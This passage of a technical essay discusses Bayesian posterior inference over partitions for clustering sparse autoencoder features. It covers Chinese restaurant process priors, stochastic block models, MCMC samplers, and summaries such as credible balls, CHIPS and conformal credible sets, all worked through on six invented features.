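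Even when clusters exist, an algorithm can make the same mistakes every time. One of Semoglou and Pavlopoulos's simulated datasets had three overlapping groups, and k-means gave almost the same result in every run. Agreement between runs was no better than chance at identifying the misclassified points, and stability across subsamples was hardly better.

Choosing an algorithm by its stability carries a similar risk. *Merged consensus clustering to assess and improve class discovery with microarray data* (Simpson, Armstrong and Jarman, 2010) presents software that compares algorithms by resampling and helps researchers select the most reliable. The comparison is useful, but an algorithm that always puts every item in one cluster would score perfectly for stability.

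Instability is easier to interpret than stability. If two features fall into different clusters in half of the resamples, the data and method do not support a claim that they belong together. If they cluster together in a high proportion of resamples, that objection no longer applies, but the proportion is not the probability that the grouping is true without a statistical model and a prior.

More replicates only make the frequency itself more precise. The simulation error of a frequency $p$ from $B$ replicates is

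$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{B}}$$

Increasing the number of replicates from 100 to 10,000 would narrow the 95% interval for D and E from 0.30–0.50 to 0.39–0.41. But every replicate uses the same dictionary and draws on the same original documents. If mathematics and code always occur together in those documents, adding replicates cannot show whether their features would separate in other text.

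## Posterior distributions over partitions

Given a statistical model of the data $y$ and a prior, Bayes' rule assigns every partition $\rho$ a posterior probability:

$$P(\rho \mid y) = \frac{P(y \mid \rho)\,P(\rho)}{\sum_{\rho'} P(y \mid \rho')\,P(\rho')}$$

The prior $P(\rho)$ is the partition's probability before the researcher looks at the data. The likelihood $P(y \mid \rho)$ is the probability that the model would generate these data if $\rho$ were the true grouping. The denominator adds up the product of prior and likelihood over all possible partitions, which makes the posterior probabilities sum to 1. No one can calculate this sum for a realistic dictionary, but it cancels in the ratio of two partitions' posterior probabilities.

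### How the prior affects the six features

A common prior is the Chinese restaurant process, named after an imagined restaurant where each new customer tends to join a crowded table. Legramanti, Rigon and Durante (2020), in *Bayesian Testing for Exogenous Partition Structures in Stochastic Block Models*, use it to group the nodes of a network. Given the clusters of the other $n-1$ items, an item joins a cluster that has $n_h$ members with probability $n_h/(n-1+\alpha)$ and starts a new one with probability $\alpha/(n-1+\alpha)$. The number $\alpha$, the concentration, controls how readily new clusters form. A partition into $H$ clusters of sizes $n_1, \dots, n_H$ has the prior probability

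$$P(\rho) = \frac{\alpha^H \prod_{h=1}^{H} (n_h - 1)!}{\prod_{v=1}^{n} (v - 1 + \alpha)}$$

For the six invented features, the denominator is the same for every partition, so only the numerator matters. Suppose that the likelihoods of P1, P2 and P3 are in the ratio 10 : 5.83 : 12.5, and that the data practically rule out the other 200 partitions. With a concentration of 1, the calculation is:

| Partition | Prior weight | Relative likelihood | Product | Posterior |
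|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: {A, B, C} {D, E, F} | 2! × 2! = 4 | 10 | 40 | 40% |
| P2: {A, B, C, D} {E, F} | 3! × 1! = 6 | 5.83 | 35 | 35% |
| P3: {A, B, C} {D} {E, F} | 2! × 0! × 1! = 2 | 12.5 | 25 | 25% |

P3 fits the data best but has the lowest posterior probability, because this prior gives less weight to its three small clusters. P2 fits worst but has the second-highest posterior probability, because the prior favours clusters of unequal size.

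With a concentration of 2, each cluster contributes an extra factor of 2. P3 has one more cluster than the others, so its weight doubles relative to theirs and it becomes the most probable partition. Two other priors give different results. One gives all partitions the same probability. The other, from *Bayesian stochastic blockmodeling* (Peixoto, 2017), gives equal probability to every number of clusters, then to every combination of cluster sizes for that number, then to every partition with those sizes.

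| Prior | Weights of P1, P2, P3 | P1 | P2 | P3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese restaurant process, concentration 1 | 4 : 6 : 2 | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| Chinese restaurant process, concentration 2 | 4 : 6 : 4 | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| All partitions equal | 1 : 1 : 1 | 35% | 21% | 44% |
| Peixoto's prior | 6 : 8 : 3 | 42% | 32% | 26% |

Peixoto warns that the equal prior, though it looks neutral, favours large numbers of clusters because there are more ways to form many clusters than few.

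A researcher who reported only the most probable partition would give D its own cluster under two of these priors and put it with mathematics under the other two. P3 becomes more probable than P1 once the concentration exceeds 1.6. The co-clustering probabilities are less sensitive to the prior. Under all four priors, A, B and C belong together with near certainty, as do E and F, and no placement of D reaches 50%. The concentration has no effect on the odds between P1 and P2, which stay at 8 to 7 because both have two clusters.

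In a simulation, Legramanti and colleagues reached the same conclusions with concentrations of 0.1, 1 and 10. But the network had three groups of 20 nodes, with a link probability of 0.8 inside groups and 0.2 between them, so the data were clear enough that the prior had little influence. A feature like D needs its own sensitivity check.

### A mixture model for decoder vectors

The likelihood depends on the kind of data. For decoder vectors, a researcher could use a mixture model, in which each cluster $h$ has parameters $\theta_h$, such as a centre and a spread, and generates its members independently. *Mean-field theory of Bayesian clustering* (2017) writes the probability of the data as a product over clusters and their members. Averaging over the unknown parameters gives the likelihood of a partition:

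$$P(X \mid \rho) = \prod_{h} \int p(\theta_h) \prod_{i \in h} p(x_i \mid \theta_h)\, d\theta_h$$

Integrating over the unknown cluster centres discourages needless clusters. Splitting a cluster lets each half have a better-fitting centre, but the model must then average over the possible values of two centres instead of one, and most of those values fit badly. The split therefore raises the likelihood only if the halves are different enough.

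Combining this likelihood with the Chinese restaurant process gives a Dirichlet process mixture model. According to *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (2024), the main attraction of this model is that it addresses uncertainty about the number of components, whereas an ordinary mixture model requires that number in advance. Most such models use Gaussian components, which can only approximate the distribution of decoder vectors, because SAE training usually fixes the vectors' length and so puts them on the surface of a sphere. Like cosine similarity, the model also ignores firing patterns.

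### A stochastic block model for features that fire together

To cluster features by joint firing, a researcher can draw a graph with a node for each feature and a link between any two that fire together often enough. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) starts from such a graph, with co-occurrence counts adjusted for how often each feature fires. The stochastic block model (SBM) assumes that the probability of a link depends only on the clusters of the two nodes. This is a reasonable starting point if features come in blocks, because thresholding a covariance matrix with a block structure gives a graph that an SBM describes well (*Learning with latent group sparsity via heat flow dynamics on networks*, 2022).

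Legramanti and colleagues average over the unknown link probabilities. If every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, a pair of clusters with $t$ possible links, $m$ of them present, contributes this factor to the likelihood:

$$\frac{m!\,(t-m)!}{(t+1)!}$$

Links inside a cluster contribute a factor of the same form. With 10 possible links, the factor is 1/110 if nine are present and 1/2,772 if five are, so the likelihood is highest when the links between any two clusters are nearly all present or nearly all absent.

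An SBM groups features that have similar links, even if they do not link to each other. In the feature families described in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, a general parent feature fires with each of its specific children, but the children rarely fire with one another. An SBM would tend to put the children in one cluster and the parent in another. A researcher who wants clusters with many internal links can use the restricted model that Zhang and Peixoto (2020) developed for that purpose in *Statistical inference of assortative community structures*.

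In the basic SBM, all members of a cluster also have about the same expected number of links. The number varies more among real features, because common ones fire alongside many others. The degree-corrected version gives each node $i$ its own activity $\theta_i$, so the expected number of links between $i$ and $j$ is $\theta_i\,\theta_j\,\lambda_{rs}$, where $r$ and $s$ are their clusters.

Peixoto compares the basic and degree-corrected SBMs on links between American political blogs in 2004. With the number of groups fixed at two, the basic SBM separated popular blogs from obscure ones, while the degree-corrected model separated Republicans from Democrats. Without degree correction, a feature study could likewise separate common features from rare ones. However, fixing the number of groups at two caused part of the problem. Models that inferred the number of groups and arranged them in a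 hierarchy all found the party division at the top level, with or without degree correction.

To choose between models, Peixoto compares description lengths, the number of bits needed to encode both the model and the graph:

$$\Sigma = -\log_2 P(y \mid \rho) - \log_2 P(\rho)$$

Adding clusters usually reduces the number of bits needed to encode the graph but increases the number needed to describe the partition. Minimising $\Sigma$ maximises the posterior, and each one-bit reduction in $\Sigma$ doubles the posterior odds. For the blogs, the basic hierarchical model needed 89,938 bits and 42 groups at the lowest level, while the best degree-corrected model needed 84,890 bits and 20 groups, so the latter fits far better. P1 and P2 differ by only 0.19 bits.

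This penalty protects against finding structure in noise. In a network of American college football teams linked by the games they played, Peixoto found 10 groups that closely matched the known conferences. After he randomised the links, the best partition had a single group. But the penalty can hide real groups. In an artificial network of 64 separate sets of 10 nodes, with all the nodes in each set linked to each other, inference with the basic prior merged the sets in pairs, giving only 32 groups.

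The review *Community detection in networks* (2016) explains that the largest number of groups this approach can find grows only with the square root of the number of nodes. Going from 1,000 features to 100,000 would raise that maximum about tenfold. A nested SBM, which models the links between groups with another SBM, is safer for large dictionaries because it relaxes this limit considerably and found all 64 sets.

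### Drawing partitions from the posterior

The full sum is infeasible to compute, so researchers sample from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). An MCMC sampler changes a partition step by step, following rules that ensure that, in the long run, it visits each partition in proportion to its posterior probability.

Legramanti and colleagues use a Gibbs sampler, which reassigns one item at a time:

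1. Take the item out of its cluster, and delete the cluster if it is now empty.
2. For each remaining cluster, multiply its number of members by the likelihood of the data with the item placed there. For a new cluster, multiply the concentration by the corresponding likelihood.
3. Choose a cluster at random, with probabilities proportional to these products.

Suppose the chain is at P1, the concentration is 1, and D is the next feature to be reassigned. Without D, the clusters are {A, B, C} and {E, F}. Joining the code features has weight 3 × 5.83 = 17.5, joining the mathematics features has weight 2 × 10 = 20, and starting a new cluster has weight 1 × 12.5 = 12.5. D therefore joins the code features with probability 35%, joins the mathematics features with probability 40%, and starts a new cluster with probability 25%. When A is reassigned, every option except rejoining B and C has negligible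 likelihood, so A stays.

Single reassignments can be too slow when a whole group has to move. If a cluster contains 150 code features and 150 mathematics features, the first code feature to leave has to form a cluster of its own. That step may be very improbable, even if separating all 150 at once would be a great improvement. Many samplers therefore also propose to merge two clusters or split one. The Metropolis-Hastings rule accepts a proposed move from $\rho$ to $\rho'$ with probability

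$$a = \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\rho' \mid y)}{P(\rho \mid y)} \times \frac{q(\rho \mid \rho')}{q(\rho' \mid \rho)}\right)$$

where $q(\rho' \mid \rho)$ is the probability of proposing $\rho'$ from $\rho$. Peixoto points out that this works with any kind of proposal, as long as the sampler can eventually reach every partition.

For example, suppose the sampler tries a merge or a split with equal probability, and picks the clusters and the way to split them at random. From P3, it proposes to merge {D} with {E, F} with probability 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. The reverse move has probability 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/12, because P1 has two clusters to choose from and {D, E, F} can be split in three ways. P1 is 1.6 times as probable as P3, so the sampler accepts the merge with probability 1.6 × 1/2 = 0.8. It always accepts the reverse split. If the acceptance rule left out the proposal probabilities, P1 would appear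 3.2 times as often as P3 instead of 1.6 times.

Random splits almost never work for large clusters, because a cluster of 300 features can be split in two in about 10⁹⁰ ways and almost all of them are bad. Practical samplers use the data to guide their proposals. To move a single node, Peixoto picks one of its neighbours at random, looks up which groups that neighbour's group usually links to, and mostly proposes one of those. He also starts the chain from a good partition, which he finds by merging smaller groups step by step.

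These guarantees apply only in the long run, so the researcher has to check whether the chain has explored enough. For their 60 simulated nodes, Legramanti and colleagues discarded the first 2,000 samples, kept 15,000, and plotted the log-likelihood to see whether it had settled. A steady plot is reassuring but doesn't prove that the chain has explored enough, because a chain stuck near one partition also produces one.

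Running several chains from very different starting points is a better test. One chain could start with all the features in a single cluster, another with each feature in its own cluster, and others at random. If one chain puts the co-clustering probability of D and E at 0.40 and another puts it at 0.05, at least one of them has not explored enough. Averaging the chains doesn't solve the problem, because if seven of ten were stuck at P2, the average would give P2 a probability of 70%, which reflects the starting points and not the posterior.

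Successive samples also resemble each other, so they carry less information than independent ones. If 10,000 samples are only as informative about D as 100 independent draws, the estimate of 0.40 has a margin of about 0.10 either way. A researcher should therefore report the effective number of draws for the pairs that matter, along with the agreement between chains.

### One best partition or many samples

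Searching for the single most probable partition usually takes less computation than sampling. In *Nonparametric Bayesian inference of the microcanonical stochastic block model*, Peixoto (2016) writes that samples are less prone to error than the most probable partition but support less specific claims. He argues that if several partitions have nearly the same description length, researchers should accept them as alternative explanations.

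He analyzed the social network of a karate club, in which the nodes are members and the links record their social ties before a dispute split the club in two. The most probable partition puts everyone in one group and has a description length of 321.3 bits. A division into leaders and followers needs 327.5 bits, and a division into the two factions that later separated needs 329.3. The one-group partition is therefore about 70 times as probable as the first alternative and 256 times as probable as the second. Yet there are so many partitions with more than one group that together they hold around half of the posterior probability, and reporting only the most probable partition would hide this by suggesting that the club had no groups.

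Even with the correct model and an exact calculation, the most probable partition can be wrong and have a low probability. *Computing Exact Clustering Posteriors with Subset Convolution* (2013) generated 20 items with 30 yes-or-no properties from five clusters, then calculated the posterior exactly under the correct model. The most probable partition had only two clusters and a probability of 2.7%. The most probable partition with five clusters had a probability of 0.05%. The data were too weak to identify one partition, but the co-clustering matrix still gave useful information about pairs of items.

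In a large dictionary, the probability of the best partition is almost meaningless. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) proves that adding items whose membership is uncertain can sharply lower the probability of a grouping. If 20 features like D were placed independently, each with a 40% probability of belonging to its most likely cluster, the most probable partition would have a probability of about 1 in 90 million, even if every other feature's cluster were certain.

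Testing only one partition can also obscure others that fit comparably well. Legramanti and colleagues compare a partition fixed in advance, such as a known anatomical division of the brain, with a model in which the partition is unknown. They use the Bayes factor, the ratio of the probabilities that the two models assign to the data. For the six features with a concentration of 1, the Bayes factor against the unknown-partition model is 72 for P1, 42 for P2 and 90 for P3. All three are high because the unknown-partition model averages over 203 partitions, most of which fit very badly, so a researcher could report strong support for whichever of the three they published.

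Modularity, a popular score for groups in networks, also has the problem that many different partitions can score almost as well as the best one. Modularity is the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share expected if links were random but every node kept its number of links. The Leiden algorithm, which several feature and neuron studies use, often maximises this score or a similar one. Zhang and Peixoto list this problem, known as extreme degeneracy, among modularity's weaknesses. The best-known study of it is by Good, de Montjoye and Clauset.

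Many partitions of a network can have nearly the same modularity. If a network has $k$ groups with equal numbers of link ends, merging two of them lowers the modularity by at most $2/k^2$. With 100 groups, that is 0.0002, on a scale whose maximum is 1. Any of 4,950 pairs can be merged, so at least that many other partitions have a modularity no more than 0.0002 below the original's. Merging five separate pairs lowers it by at most 0.001 and can be done in about 16 quadrillion ways.

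Researchers cannot judge from modularity alone whether a difference of 0.0002 matters. Peixoto (2021) explains in *Inferring, explaining, and compressing* that one can turn any score $W$ into a posterior by making the probability of each partition proportional to $e^{\beta W}$. But the choice of $\beta$ is arbitrary. A small value spreads the probability over many partitions, and a very large one concentrates it on the highest-scoring partition. An explicit model of the data removes this arbitrary choice, although the resulting certainty is only as reliable as the model's assumptions.

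Peixoto recommends sampling for predictions and leans towards maximising when the aim is a precise summary and computing power is scarce. Most papers on feature clusters aim at a summary, so maximising may suit them, but they still need to report substantial alternatives to the best partition, as the karate club example shows. He also cautions that individual samples tend to contain noise, so picking an attractive one from the chain would be worse than reporting the best partition.

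### Neurons and transistors

Jonas and Kording (2015) applied this approach to real circuits in *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics*. Their main dataset covered 950 neurons from a mouse retina. They extended an SBM so that the probability of a connection also depended on the distance between two cells, and added the depth of each cell body and of its synapses. A Dirichlet process prior let them infer the number of cell types from the data.

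The researchers ran at least 20 chains from different random starting points and took one sample from the end of each. From these samples, they estimated the probability that any two cells are of the same type. The resulting matrix showed clear blocks that largely matched the broad types known to anatomists. The model found fewer types than the 71 in the original anatomical list, and the researchers suggest that larger datasets would allow finer distinctions.

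They also analysed 279 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* and part of a 1970s microprocessor, the MOS 6502. In the worm, the clusters mostly separated motor, sensory and connecting neurons, though one group of motor neurons was hard to explain. In the microprocessor, the clusters matched functions that a computer architect would recognise, such as transistors that store a state. The microprocessor is especially relevant to feature clusters because its designers know what the parts do.

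The sampler is the weak point. Jonas and Kording started each chain on a flattened posterior so that it could move freely, then gradually restored the posterior over 900 steps. They ran only 100 more steps before taking the sample. With so few steps, the share of chains that end near a given partition may depend on the restoring schedule as well as on the posterior. Jonas and Kording checked that the method recovered known types in simulated data of similar size, but acknowledge that it may over- or underestimate the true spread. Their matrix is good evidence for the broad blocks, but a value of 0.40 for a particular pair of cells would be much less reliable.

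A search of preprints found no posterior over clusters of features from an artificial neural network. The closest studies instead report how stable their clusters are. *From Token Lists to Graph Motifs* (2026), for example, clusters SAE features from GPT-2 Small by the patterns of tokens around their strongest activations, and reports that the clusters are stable across random seeds and settings. Posterior sampling has worked on biological and engineered circuits, but its value for learned features remains untested.

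### Objections and replies

A posterior is only as credible as its likelihood, and no one knows how a network's features arose. Jonas and Kording tested their model on simulated data that violated its assumptions. When cells could belong to several types at once, the model greatly overestimated the number of types because it created one for each combination. When types varied continuously, it did poorly overall. Both situations are plausible for features. D responds to code and mathematics, so it may have its own cluster in P3 because the clustering model doesn't allow overlapping groups.

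In reply, Peixoto argues that every clustering method corresponds to some model of the data, and that an explicit model at least lets others examine its assumptions. Researchers can also compare several models on the same data. For a network of books about American politics, Peixoto obtained 1,938 bits without overlapping groups and 1,931 with them. He considers the 7-bit difference too small to reject either model firmly, although it corresponds to odds of 128 to 1. For most networks, the models without overlap do better. These comparisons can identify the best model tried, but they can't show that it is good enough. Researchers also can't use them to choose between decoder vectors and firing patterns, because those are different data.

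A mixture model can be overconfident about which cluster a high-dimensional vector belongs to if it treats related coordinates as independent. Suppose that each of the 768 coordinates of a GPT-2 decoder vector favours one cluster over another by a factor of 1.01. If the model treats them as independent, together they give odds of about 2,100 to 1, or a probability of 99.95%. If the coordinates are so closely related that they contain only as much information as 77 independent ones, the odds should be about 2 to 1, or a probability of 68%.

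One remedy is to reduce the number of dimensions first, but this introduces its own uncertainty. *A Generalized Bayesian Approach to Clustering with Dimension Reduction* (2026) compresses the data with an autoencoder and then samples partitions, but it states that the samples do not reflect uncertainty about the compressed representation. Any posterior based on a single SAE dictionary likewise omits uncertainty about the dictionary, since training with another seed would have produced different features.

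Another remedy is generalised Bayesian inference, which replaces the likelihood with a loss function that measures how badly a partition fits. *Beyond point estimation* (2025) describes this as an alternative to a full model of the data. The method avoids some doubtful assumptions, but the analyst still has to choose how much weight to give the loss, and that choice affects how certain the results look.

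Dirichlet process mixtures also tend to produce surplus small clusters, partly because of their prior. A partition that separates one particular feature from a cluster of $n$ has $\alpha/(n-1)$ times the prior probability of the partition that keeps the cluster intact. Any of the $n$ features could be the one separated, so together these partitions have about $\alpha$ times the intact partition's probability. With a concentration $\alpha$ of 1, one stray feature is therefore about as probable as none under the prior, however large the cluster is. The likelihood has to rule out every possible stray, and a larger dictionary has more of them.

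The Dirichlet process's tendency to put strays in clusters of their own is a good reason not to treat the number of clusters as a finding. It has much less effect on the probability that two features cluster together. If one random member of a 300-feature cluster were set apart in half of the samples, that probability would fall by only about 0.003 for a typical pair in the cluster. A different prior on the number of clusters, such as Peixoto's, is also worth trying, because a conclusion that holds under both priors doesn't depend on how the Dirichlet process treats strays.

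Computing time is a serious obstacle for some models. Jonas and Kording needed eight hours for 950 neurons. If the time grew with the number of pairs, 100,000 features would take about 10 years on the same hardware. Sparse graphs take far less time, because one pass of Peixoto's sampler takes time proportional to the number of links, regardless of the number of groups. He reports using it on networks with 10 to 100 million links. A graph of 100,000 features with 100 links each has 5 million, so a single pass is feasible. The checks described above are the only way to tell whether the chain would explore such a large space adequately.

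Storage is also manageable. A full co-clustering matrix for 100,000 features has about 5 billion distinct pairs, but 1,000 sampled partitions require only 100 million cluster labels. A researcher can calculate any matrix entry from these labels when needed.

Approximate methods can reduce the computation further. Pakman and Paninski (2018), in *Amortized Bayesian inference for clustering models*, trained a neural network to draw independent samples from an approximate posterior, each taking about as much computation as one pass of a Gibbs sampler. *Fast Learning of Clusters and Topics via Sparse Posteriors* (2016) limits how many clusters each item can have a nonzero probability of joining, which lets it handle hundreds or thousands of clusters. It is sensible to run a full sampler on a few hundred features and check that the approximation gives similar co-clustering probabilities.

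Dependence between links is harder to deal with. An SBM treats links as independent given the clusters, but if 10 features fire in the same block of text, that one block adds to the counts of 45 pairs, which the model treats as separate evidence. Peixoto's reply to critics of this assumption is that other methods, including modularity, make it implicitly. That is a fair defence of the SBM against those methods, but it doesn't make the SBM's probabilities accurate.

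If dependence led the model to count every piece of evidence about the six features twice, the correct likelihood ratios would be the square roots of the original ones. With a concentration of 1, and assuming that the other partitions stayed negligible, the posterior would be 37% for P1, 42% for P2 and 21% for P3. P2 would replace P1 as the most probable partition because the prior has more influence when the evidence is weaker.

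Some SBMs correct for triadic closure, the tendency of two nodes with a shared neighbour to be linked. *Emergence of network communities driven by local rules* (2025) mentions these models but uses the ordinary degree-corrected SBM. For features, a more direct check is to resample whole documents, rebuild the graph and recalculate the posterior. If the co-clustering probability of D and E ranged from 0.1 to 0.8 across resamples, reporting only the 0.40 from a single graph would greatly understate the uncertainty.

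## Summarising many partitions in a report

A posterior sample can contain tens of thousands of partitions, but a paper has room for only a handful. Researchers can't always report the most frequent one, because in many of the examples Wade and Ghahramani examined, the sampler never visited the same partition twice.

### One representative partition

Wade and Ghahramani instead choose the partition with the lowest expected loss. A loss function $L(\rho, \hat\rho)$ measures how bad it would be to report $\hat\rho$ if the true partition were $\rho$. Since no one knows the true partition, they average the loss over the $M$ sampled partitions:

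$$\rho^* = \arg\min_{\hat\rho}\ \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(\rho^{(m)}, \hat\rho)$$

The simplest loss is 0 if the reported partition is exactly right and 1 otherwise. Minimising it gives the mode, the most probable partition. Wade and Ghahramani object that this loss penalises a partition with one misplaced item as much as one with hundreds.

Binder loss counts the pairs of items that one partition puts together and the other keeps apart. Its expected value depends only on the co-clustering probabilities $p_{ij}$:

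$$\sum_{i<j}\left|\,\mathbf{1}[i \text{ and } j \text{ together in } \hat\rho] - p_{ij}\right|$$

For P1, only the pairs that include D contribute. P1 separates D from A, B and C, which adds 3 × 0.35, and joins it to E and F, which adds 2 × (1 − 0.40), for a total of 2.25 pairs. The expected VI is the average VI between the reported partition and the samples. The VI is 1.00 bit between P1 and P2, 0.46 bits between P1 and P3, and 0.54 bits between P2 and P3.

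| Reported partition | Share of samples | Expected Binder loss (pairs) | Expected VI (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1: {A, B, C} {D, E, F} | 40% | 2.25 | 0.46 |
| P2: {A, B, C, D} {E, F} | 35% | 2.75 | 0.54 |
| P3: {A, B, C} {D} {E, F} | 25% | 1.85 | 0.37 |

Both losses are lower for P3 than for P1 or P2, even though P3 is the least frequent of the three, and none of the other 200 possible partitions does better. This is because P3 lies between P1 and P2. Changing the report from P1 to P3 adds 0.46 bits to the distance to each of the 40 samples of P1, but subtracts 0.46 bits from the distance to each of the other 60. P1 would be the better choice only if it made up more than half of the samples, and the same is true of P2. Neither reached 50% under any of the four priors in the previous section, so P3 is the best choice under all of them, although the mode changed with the prior.

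P3 is easy to misread, however, because D has a cluster of its own in only 25 of the 100 partitions. A caption should therefore say that D has no settled cluster. Choosing P3 also assumes that wrongly separating two features is as bad as wrongly joining them. If it were twice as bad, P1 would have the lowest expected Binder loss.

Binder loss and VI often rank partitions differently on larger datasets. Suppose that 1,000 features form two clusters of 500. Reporting a single cluster gets 250,000 pairs wrong, and reporting 1,000 separate features gets 249,500 wrong, so the second answer has a slightly lower Binder loss. But the single cluster is much closer to the truth in VI, at 1.00 bit compared with 8.97 bits for the separate features. Wade and Ghahramani recommend VI because Binder loss tends to split clusters in this way.

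Balocchi and Wade's *Beyond point estimation* shows how widely point estimates of a partition can disagree. They drew 600 points from two heavily overlapping groups and fitted a Dirichlet process mixture. The mode and the VI estimate each had one cluster, an estimate based on the ARI had four, and the Binder estimate had 59, so none had two. Researchers should therefore name the loss along with the partition, and be especially wary of a cluster count taken from a Binder estimate.

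### Credible balls

A representative partition needs some measure of how far the others spread around it. Wade and Ghahramani use a credible ball, which contains every partition within a distance $\epsilon$ of the reported one:

$$B_\epsilon(\rho^*) = \{\rho : d(\rho, \rho^*) \le \epsilon\}$$

The ball's radius is the smallest $\epsilon$ for which the ball has a stated posterior probability, such as 95%. In the example, a ball of radius 0 around P3 has probability 25%. At a radius of 0.46 bits the ball also includes P1 and its probability rises to 65%. At 0.54 bits it also includes P2 and its probability reaches 100%, so the 95% ball has a radius of 0.54 bits.

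Few readers have an intuition for 0.54 bits, so Wade and Ghahramani also report the ball's extreme members: the farthest partition overall, the farthest among those with the fewest clusters, and the farthest among those with the most. They consider only partitions with positive estimated probability. Here, P2 is both the farthest overall and the farthest among those with the fewest clusters, and P3 itself is the farthest among those with the most, so the summary omits P1, the most probable partition.

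The ball also contains implausible partitions. Seven of the 203 partitions lie within 0.54 bits of P3. Four of these never occur in the samples, and each of the four separates features that are always together, such as E and F.

Friel and Rastelli (2018), in *Discussion of the article "Bayesian cluster analysis"*, make this objection for posteriors with several modes, where a ball wide enough to reach all the modes also includes irrelevant partitions between them. They simulated points spread evenly over a square and fitted a Gaussian mixture. The representative partition looked sensible, but the extreme members of the ball were so different from it that they gave little idea of which partitions were inside. They suggest listing every partition above a certain posterior probability instead. That works for the six features, where the list has three entries, but not for a large dictionary,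 where each partition's probability is tiny.

*Discussion on Bayesian Cluster Analysis* (2018) asks whether a 95% credible ball would contain the true clustering in 95% of repeated studies. The construction doesn't guarantee this, because the 95% is the ball's posterior probability.

### Stating only what is nearly certain

Page and colleagues' *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (November 2025) calls the interpretation of credible balls "opaque", because their members need have nothing in common except closeness to the centre. It proposes an alternative, CHIPS (conditional high-inclusion probability subset), which reports a subpartition, meaning a partition of a subset of the items. A sampled partition agrees with a subpartition if it groups those items in exactly the same way, however it groups the rest. For a threshold such as 95%, CHIPS looks for the subpartition that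 covers the most items while at least 95% of the samples agree with it. If several tie, it takes the most probable.

No one can check every subpartition, so the algorithm builds them up one item at a time:

1. Start with a single item.
2. Try every remaining item in every existing cluster and in a new cluster of its own.
3. Keep the addition that leaves the largest share of samples in agreement, and repeat until no items remain.
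4. Start again from other items and use the best result.

Each subpartition contains the one before it, so the probability cannot rise as the list grows. Starting from A, the algorithm adds B, C, E and F in some order without lowering the probability, because all 100 partitions group these five features as {A, B, C} {E, F}. It adds D last. The most probable place for D is with E and F, and adding it there lowers the probability from 1 to 0.40. At a threshold of 95%, the published result would be {A, B, C} {E, F} with probability 1 and D unassigned. P1, P2 and P3 are the only partitions of the six features compatible with this result.

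Page and colleagues also summarise the whole curve in one number, AUChips, the area under it. If $p_\ell$ is the highest probability found for a subpartition of $\ell$ items, then

$$\text{AUChips} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} p_\ell$$

A value of 1 means all the samples agree. The score for the six features is (5 × 1 + 0.40)/6 = 0.90. In a simulation with four groups of 25 points, the score was 0.996 when the groups were well separated. When they overlapped heavily, the score was 0.405 and the 95% subpartition covered only 14 of the 100 points.

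The method is most useful when the number of clusters is clear but their membership isn't. Page and colleagues analysed the walking patterns of 196 patients who had had knee surgery. The posterior probability of four clusters was 0.978, but the 95% subpartition contained only 53 patients, and AUChips was 0.51. Adding the most doubtful patient would have cut the subpartition's probability from 0.95 to 0.41.

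An AUChips score doesn't show whether one item is very uncertain or many are slightly uncertain. A clustering of the 85 *Federalist Papers* by their use of common words also scored 0.90, but its 95% subpartition left out 30 essays. The score can also be high when the clustering is wrong. When the simulated groups overlapped heavily and the model had to estimate everything from the data, it often put all the points in one cluster with near certainty.

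The requirement that all the placements hold at once is hard to meet in a large dictionary. If each feature's placement were 99.9% certain and independent of the others, a 95% subpartition could include only about 51 features, whether the dictionary had 1,000 or 100,000. A 50% threshold would allow about 690. Real placements depend on one another, which helps, but an almost empty subpartition for a whole dictionary may give little information about any one cluster. Page and colleagues also give each cluster in the subpartition its own probability, which doesn't shrink in this way. A researcher with a claim about code features could apply CHIPS to just those features and their nearest neighbours.

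### Testing whether a given partition is plausible

Some questions concern a partition that someone has already published or proposed. *Conformalized Bayesian Inference, with Applications to Random Partition Models* (Bariletto, Ho and Rinaldo, 2025) addresses them with conformal prediction, a general method for constructing a set that will contain the next observation with a stated probability. Here, the next observation is another draw from the posterior.

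They divide the sampled partitions into a training set of size $S$ and a calibration set of size $N$. Any partition $\rho$ then gets a score, which is high if many training partitions are close to it:

$$s(\rho) = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{t=1}^{S} e^{-\gamma\, d(\rho,\, \rho_t)}$$

Here $d$ is usually the VI, and $\gamma$ controls how quickly a training partition's influence fades with distance. The next step compares the score with those of the calibration partitions:

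$$\hat{p}(\rho) = \frac{\#\{\text{calibration partitions with a score} \le s(\rho)\} + 1}{N + 1}$$

The 95% credible set contains every partition for which $\hat{p}$ is at least 0.05.

Suppose that the 100 partitions of the six features form the calibration set, and that a training set has P1, P2 and P3 in the same proportions. With $\gamma$ = 0.5, the value in one of Bariletto and colleagues' examples, the results are:

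| Partition | Score | $\hat{p}$ | In the 95% set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 | 0.84 | 1.00 | Yes |
| P1 | 0.81 | 0.75 | Yes |
| P2 | 0.78 | 0.36 | Yes |
| All six features in one cluster | 0.58 | 0.01 | No |

The set contains only P1, P2 and P3, so it excludes the four implausible partitions in the credible ball. The highest-scoring calibration partition, here P3, also serves as a representative. The choice of representative depends on $\gamma$, because a larger value gives more weight to exact repeats, and P1 scores higher than P3 once $\gamma$ exceeds about 1.57.

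If the draws are independent, a new one falls in the set with at least 95% probability, whatever the shape of the posterior. MCMC draws are not independent, so Bariletto and colleagues keep only widely spaced ones. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 1,000 calibration draws and no tied scores, the set's posterior probability will be within about 4.5 percentage points of 95% for at least 95% of calibration sets.

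A low $\hat{p}$ means the partition is unusual for this posterior, and they stress that it isn't evidence about how the data arose. The set is also hard to describe in words, because a researcher can check whether a partition belongs to it but can't list its members when the dictionary is large. The set is useful to a reader who wants to know whether an earlier paper's clusters are compatible with a new analysis.

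### Posteriors with several modes

Peixoto's karate club posterior has three modes, one around each of the partitions described earlier. A single representative partition leaves out two of them or, like P3, may fall between modes.

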